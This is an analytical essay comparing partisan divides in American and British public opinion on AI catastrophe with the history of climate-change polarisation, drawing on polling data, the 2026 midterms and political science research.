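The Democrats won the midterms, and most voters who disliked AI supported them. In the final results of CNN's voter poll, 65 per cent of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate thought AI would mostly hurt society, and 88 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*.

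Fewer than three in ten Democratic voters called AI data centres crucial to their choice, compared with 23 per cent of all voters. Democrats won about 54 per cent of the vote, so if 28 per cent of their voters called the issue crucial, they won about two-thirds of everyone who did. If only 25 per cent did, the share would be 59 per cent. These are rough estimates, but in both cases Republicans won a substantial minority of the voters who called the issue crucial.

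Most of those Democratic voters would probably have voted the same way without AI. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters, in which about four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. Even among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, about half told CNN's pollsters that neither party could handle AI better.

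None of this shows how people who feared extinction voted. Opposition to local data centres was more bipartisan than that fear. CBS News found that most opponents of a local data centre backed Democrats, and that Democrats such as Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, had made the issue central to their campaigns. But most Republicans didn't want a data centre nearby either, and still voted Republican.

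The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful local measures to restrict data centres were in Ohio, a state Trump had carried two years earlier. Some of those measures banned new data centres, while others only changed zoning or required approval. Sanders responded to the results by calling for a national ban.

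## How does public opinion on AI catastrophe compare with opinion on climate change?

In October 2026, the party gap on whether AI poses a high risk of human extinction was 16 points. In March, the gap on whether people are causing global warming was 62 points, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* People who fear a backlash over AI usually cite climate change as the precedent, and the party gap on climate change was also once small.

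### How global warming became a party issue

In 1986 only about four in ten Americans had heard or read anything about the greenhouse effect, according to the polls that Nisbet and Myers collected in *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (2007). In June 1988, during a hot, dry summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. By September nearly six in ten had heard of the greenhouse effect, and by 2006 about nine in ten had.

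At first neither party was closely identified with climate change. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That December, President Clinton's negotiators nevertheless agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which required only richer countries to cut their emissions.

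Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after the White House campaigned for a treaty that autumn. The national totals hardly changed, but the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans diverged. In *The Politicization of Climate Change*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) tracked this split through a decade of Gallup polls. The first two rows below come from their work and the rest from Gallup's 2026 report.

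| Belief | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming's effects have begun | 2001 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| Global warming's effects have begun | 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 |
| Global warming's effects have begun | 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | +20 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2026 | 90% | 28% | +62 |

The 2023 LessWrong post *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, which warned about polarising the public over AI, drew its lesson from a 2013 paper on this history by the political scientist Deborah Guber. The post exaggerates when it claims that half of the public grew more sceptical. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity for climate change fell by 24 points, which is far less than half of the public, and some of that fall may come from people switching parties rather than changing their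 views on the climate.

Worry about climate change has changed differently from belief in it. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about climate change. Since 2017 the averages have been 69 and 11 per cent, so the gap widened mostly because Democrats became more worried. The gap over AI ending humanity also opened because liberals became more worried.

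The partisan gap on AI has moved faster, though. The gap between the parties on whether warming had begun grew by about 3 points a year between 2001 and 2010. In Pew's annual question about AI in daily life, Democrats' worry rose 20 points relative to Republicans' in three years. The speeds are only roughly comparable, because Republicans were more worried at first, so much of that change closed the existing gap, and the question wasn't about catastrophe.

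Most Americans had known about global warming for years before the parties split over it, but a party gap over AI catastrophe appeared while only about a third of people named AI unprompted as a threat to humanity. Many voters may therefore learn their party's position at the same time as they learn what the argument is.

### Why did the climate gap grow?

One explanation, from McCright and Dunlap, is that an organised campaign by industry and conservative think tanks gave Republican politicians and voters their reasons to doubt climate science. From 1989, oil, coal and car companies backed the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that stressed the uncertainty of the science and opposed limits on emissions. Conservative think tanks published books and reports that questioned the science.

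The campaign surely supplied many of the arguments that people still repeat. But it was already active in the early 1990s, when the parties held similar views on climate change, and it can't explain why Democrats became *more* convinced.

Other researchers emphasise the role of politicians. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* discusses a report in which Riley Dunlap, the same sociologist, found that Democrats were growing more concerned about global warming while Republicans remained dismissive. The blog attributes this to voters following their own party's leaders.

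Merkley and Stecula analysed decades of news coverage in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) and found that Democratic politicians appeared in stories about climate change more often than Republican politicians or organised sceptics did. Scepticism also tended to rise after Democratic messages increased. On their account, many Republicans formed their views by hearing Democrats and taking the opposite side. If so, an advocate could lose Republican support by recruiting a famous Democrat, even if no Republican leader replied.

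That account implies that conservatives should have become less worried about AI after Bernie Sanders and other Democrats called for limits. YouGov's September 2026 figures show no sign of this, although Sanders had made his proposal only weeks earlier.

A third explanation is identity. Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 Americans on their knowledge of science and their numerical skills, and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. The people with the highest scores were the most divided, which is not what we would expect if people disagreed because some of them didn't understand the science. Among people with egalitarian values, those with higher scores saw more danger, while among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom, those with higher scores saw slightly less.

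Kahan argued that it makes sense for each person to share their group's view on climate change. A car mechanic in a conservative town can't affect the climate by believing in climate change, but he can lose friends and customers. People who reason well are also better at finding reasons to keep the view their friends share.

A recent survey supports a weaker version of this. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report Pew's interviews with 3,524 adults that March. Democrats with more education were more likely to blame human activity for warming, but among Republicans education made no difference. So the parties differed most among educated people, although education didn't make Republicans more sceptical. (Years of schooling are also a cruder measure than a science test.)

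Identity can explain why the division has lasted and why more information doesn't end it, but it can't easily explain when the division began, because conservatives valued free enterprise in 1990 as much as in 2010. Politicians' behaviour fits the timing better, since the gap opened once a Democratic White House was promoting a costly treaty. The three explanations may all be partly right. Industry may have supplied arguments that politicians turned into party positions and that people then held to out of loyalty.

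### Surveys that ask about both risks

A few surveys have asked the same people about AI and climate change, which avoids comparing polls with different wording.

Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers ran the survey in July and August 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. The previous year, YouGov had asked Britons to pick up to three causes from a list.

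| Cause of extinction | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 | Written down unprompted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| A pandemic | 29% | 37% |
| An asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Nearly everyone who wrote their own answers gave three, while people who used the list picked about two on average, so we would expect higher figures in the second column. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids had higher shares when people wrote their own answers. Nuclear weapons had a lower share, but many people wrote only "war", and 75 per cent mentioned either war or weapons of mass destruction. AI is the only cause whose share fell by about half without a similar explanation.

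Rethink Priorities offered two possible reasons. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it but fear looking silly. The first seems more likely, since respondents typed their answers in private. The two surveys were also a year apart, but AI was in the news more during that year, which should have raised its share.

This survey is over two years old. In the Existential Risk Observatory's American series, the share of respondents naming AI has more than doubled since April 2024, so AI would probably score higher in Britain today too.

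YouGov also used its list in the United States in August 2025 and again that September, in *The Rapture* (2025). It does not appear to have published a repeat from 2026.

| Cause of extinction | August 2025 | September 2025 | Party gap, August | Party gap, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% | +1 | +3 |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% | +44 | +48 |
| AI | 16% | 12% | −6 | 0 |

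When the same people answered the same question, the parties differed widely on climate change but only slightly on AI. The partisan split on AI was closer to the one on nuclear war, which about half of each party picked. Both AI gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Democrats might have named AI more often if so many of them hadn't used one of their three choices on climate change. Rethink Priorities raised the same possibility about Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the least likely to mention climate change and the most likely to mention AI. The three-choice limit probably made little difference in the American poll, because Democrats who gave an answer used only about 2.5 choices on average.

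The fall from 16 to 12 per cent is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. A real fall would be odd, because the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out less than two weeks before the September interviews. In the later poll, the question also followed ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have changed how people thought about extinction. The share of Republicans who answered "don't know" rose from 10 to 19 per cent between the two polls.

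More Americans pick climate change as a leading cause of human extinction than think it is likely to cause it, while the opposite is true of AI. In December 2025, 25 per cent told YouGov that climate change was likely to cause human extinction, compared with the 35 per cent who had picked it from the list in September. At least one person in ten must therefore have picked it without thinking it likely. Only 12 per cent picked AI in September, but in October 53 per cent said it was likely to destroy humanity one day. Even The Argument's lower figure, the 27 per cent of voters that Jain reported, is about double the share who picked AI from the list.

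Many people, then, give climate change as a standard answer when asked what could end humanity, whether or not they expect it to. They agree that AI is a danger when a pollster describes it but don't put it among the top three, as you would expect with a newer risk.

Rankings like these can also change within weeks. In January 2022, 43 per cent of Britons picked nuclear war from YouGov's list and 42 per cent picked climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war rose to 61 per cent while climate change was almost unchanged at 41. The warnings of September 2026 could have raised the share picking AI in the same way, and repeating the American poll would show whether they did.

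Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) opens with the claim, based on Chapman University's survey of fears, that Americans now fear AI more than climate change. The fears it lists from the survey don't include extinction by AI. More people feared AI harming politics or the economy than feared climate change, but fewer feared AI replacing workers or damaging relationships. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 49.7 per cent feared AI harming the economy, and that the third to tenth fears were too close together to rank with confidence.

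### The two risks side by side

The table gives the nearest matching figures for each risk. All are American except those in the second row.

| Measure | Climate change | AI catastrophe | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard of it | No recent figure, but 82% take a position on whether or why the Earth is warming (Kennedy and Pula, March 2026) | No figure, but 69% had followed AI companies' calls for a slowdown (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026) | No |
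| Name it unprompted as a cause of extinction | 58% (Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024) | 9% (same survey) | Yes |
| Pick it from a list of causes | 35% (YouGov, September 2025) | 12% (same survey) | Yes |
| Think it likely to cause extinction | 25% (YouGov, December 2025) | 27% (Jain, May–June 2026) | Roughly |
| See a serious threat | 45% expect a threat to their way of life (Gallup, March 2026) | 33% see a high risk of extinction (ABC/Washington Post, October 2026) | No |
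| Party gap on that threat | +56 | +16 | No |
| Party gap when picking from a list | +48 (YouGov, September 2025) | 0 (same survey) | Yes |
| Call it very important to their vote | 41% (Pew, October 2026) | 44% (same survey) | Nearly |

Pew asked voters about "environment and climate policy" and about AI in general, so the last row covers more than either catastrophe.

The party gap on climate change also depends less on question wording than the gap on AI does. Gallup asks whether warming is caused by human pollution or natural changes, and 64 per cent choose pollution. Pew also lets people say that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they aren't sure, and only 48 per cent blame human activity. Yet both find a large party gap, 62 points in Gallup's poll and 54 in Pew's. On AI, changing the question can reverse the gap, as it did between the Fox News and YouGov polls of early 2026.

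If an issue is settled along party lines, the gap between the parties should be roughly the same however pollsters ask about it. AI catastrophe did not meet that standard in March 2026, although the gaps have been in the same direction since September.

Climate change and AI are most alike in how little they matter to voters. In *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026), climate change ranked ninth of 13 national problems, and 39 per cent of adults called it a very big problem. Pew's list did not include AI. In Research!America (2026), 14.5 per cent put climate change among the country's three most serious issues, down from 26.4 per cent in 2024. The fall may partly reflect a change in the answer options, because "political conflict" went from 27.2 per cent to exactly zero over the same period, which suggests it was no longer listed.

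Long-term climate surveys suggest that time alone doesn't make an issue a higher priority. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports on American surveys in which 35 per cent of registered voters called global warming very important to their vote in autumn 2025, only 3 points more than in 2014. Over the same period, the figure had risen by 12 points among liberal Democrats, to 65 per cent, and fallen by 4 points among conservative Republicans, to 4 per cent.

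Part of the reason, for both risks, may be that they seem distant from people's own lives. In YouGov's December poll, 41 per cent of Americans expected climate change to do a large amount of harm to the world in the next 50 years, but only 16 per cent expected it to do that much harm to them personally.

### Do scientists agree?

Kennedy and Pula note that almost all climate scientists say the planet is warming mostly because of human activity, but only 21 per cent of Republicans agree. Opinion polarised despite the expert agreement, and without Republicans ceasing to trust scientists altogether. In the spring survey for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 71 per cent of registered voters trusted climate scientists as a source of information about global warming, more than trusted family and friends.

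AI researchers disagree about the risk of catastrophe much more than climate scientists disagree about climate change. A politician can quote Yann LeCun, one of the field's most famous scientists, to dismiss the danger, or several others to stress it.

Experts disagree about the danger of AI, so a person can reject the argument for it without rejecting a scientific consensus. This makes ordinary disagreement about AI more likely. It doesn't by itself make a split between the parties much more likely, since either party could side with either group of experts. If anything, doubting the danger of AI should be less tied to a person's identity than doubting climate science, because it doesn't set them against scientists as a group.

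### What if the companies themselves give the warning?

Oil companies had strong reasons to play down global warming, and the lobby groups they paid did so for years. By contrast, in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all agreed that it was time to pace the development of AI, their own product, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

AI industry leaders have said publicly that the danger is real, which makes it harder to run an organised campaign to cast doubt on it. Conservatives who admire business also hear the warning from businessmen, though those in Engagious' focus groups found this unconvincing. In this respect, AI is less likely than climate change to divide the parties.

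But companies can fight regulation without denying the danger. Opponents of SB 1047, the Californian AI bill, attacked it as red tape and didn't have to argue about extinction. Some critics on the left also suspect that the companies' warnings are a sales pitch, whereas the left rarely doubted climate scientists in this way. That suspicion cuts across party lines and could leave sceptics on both sides.

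### Will people see the damage?

People can see the harm climate change does, and this has some effect on opinion. Gallup found that in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter (2012, 2016 and 2017), the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least 5 percentage points higher than the year before.

However, visible damage hasn't brought the parties together. Only 28 per cent of Republicans think the effects of warming have begun, and the share who worry a great deal about it fell to a new low of 6 per cent in 2026. People can easily dismiss weather as evidence of warming, because any one storm or warm winter could have happened without it.

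People can see smaller AI incidents before the worst catastrophe, which nobody would survive to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a known culprit, so in that respect it was more like the invasion of Ukraine than a warm winter. LeCun and those who fear a catastrophe still disagreed about what it meant.

An incident that hurt many ordinary people could therefore raise concern in both parties quickly, as the invasion did for nuclear war in Britain. It could also split them if one party's leaders were in office at the time and had to defend their record. In the seven months between May and December 2025, the share of Republicans who expected climate change to seriously damage the world economy fell from 48 to 29 per cent, so even views on an old issue can move fast. (The May poll offered a longer list of outcomes, which may explain some of the fall.)

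Data centres are the part of AI that people can already see. In Gallup's March poll, 46 per cent of adults worried a great deal about data centres' effect on the environment, compared with 44 per cent for global warming, according to UPI (2026). Opposition to noisy data centres may bring Republicans into the debate about AI, but it could also tie AI to environmentalism, which is already associated with Democrats.

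### Who would pay?

Public opinion on AI looks most likely to divide by party, as opinion on climate did, over the cost of policy. Most of the cost of cutting emissions falls on people who drive a lot, heat large houses or work in coal, oil and gas, and many of them live in Republican states. The parties split over climate science after a treaty had tied accepting it to costly emissions cuts.

Support for climate policy depends heavily on the remedy, and people who don't consider the problem urgent will still back one that costs them little. In the Yale and George Mason survey, only 11 per cent of conservative Republicans said global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. But 85 per cent supported federal money to help farmers store carbon in their soil, and 56 per cent supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Only 31 per cent supported moving the whole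 economy to clean energy by 2050.

So far, the remedies for AI catastrophe look cheap to most voters. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and the companies would bear most of the expense. Even a pause would cost a nurse or a farmer little today. That would change if millions of people's incomes came to depend on AI, or their pensions on the value of AI companies. Limits on AI would then cost many people money, as limits on petrol do.

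Voters could also object to losing national power, and the parties already differ on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. Most Republicans (54 per cent) still support American participation in international efforts on climate change, so an AI treaty would start with no advantage over a climate treaty among them. When the Senate voted 95–0 in 1997, its main objection was that a climate treaty would bind the United States but not countries such as China. Some conservatives already have the same worry about limits on AI.
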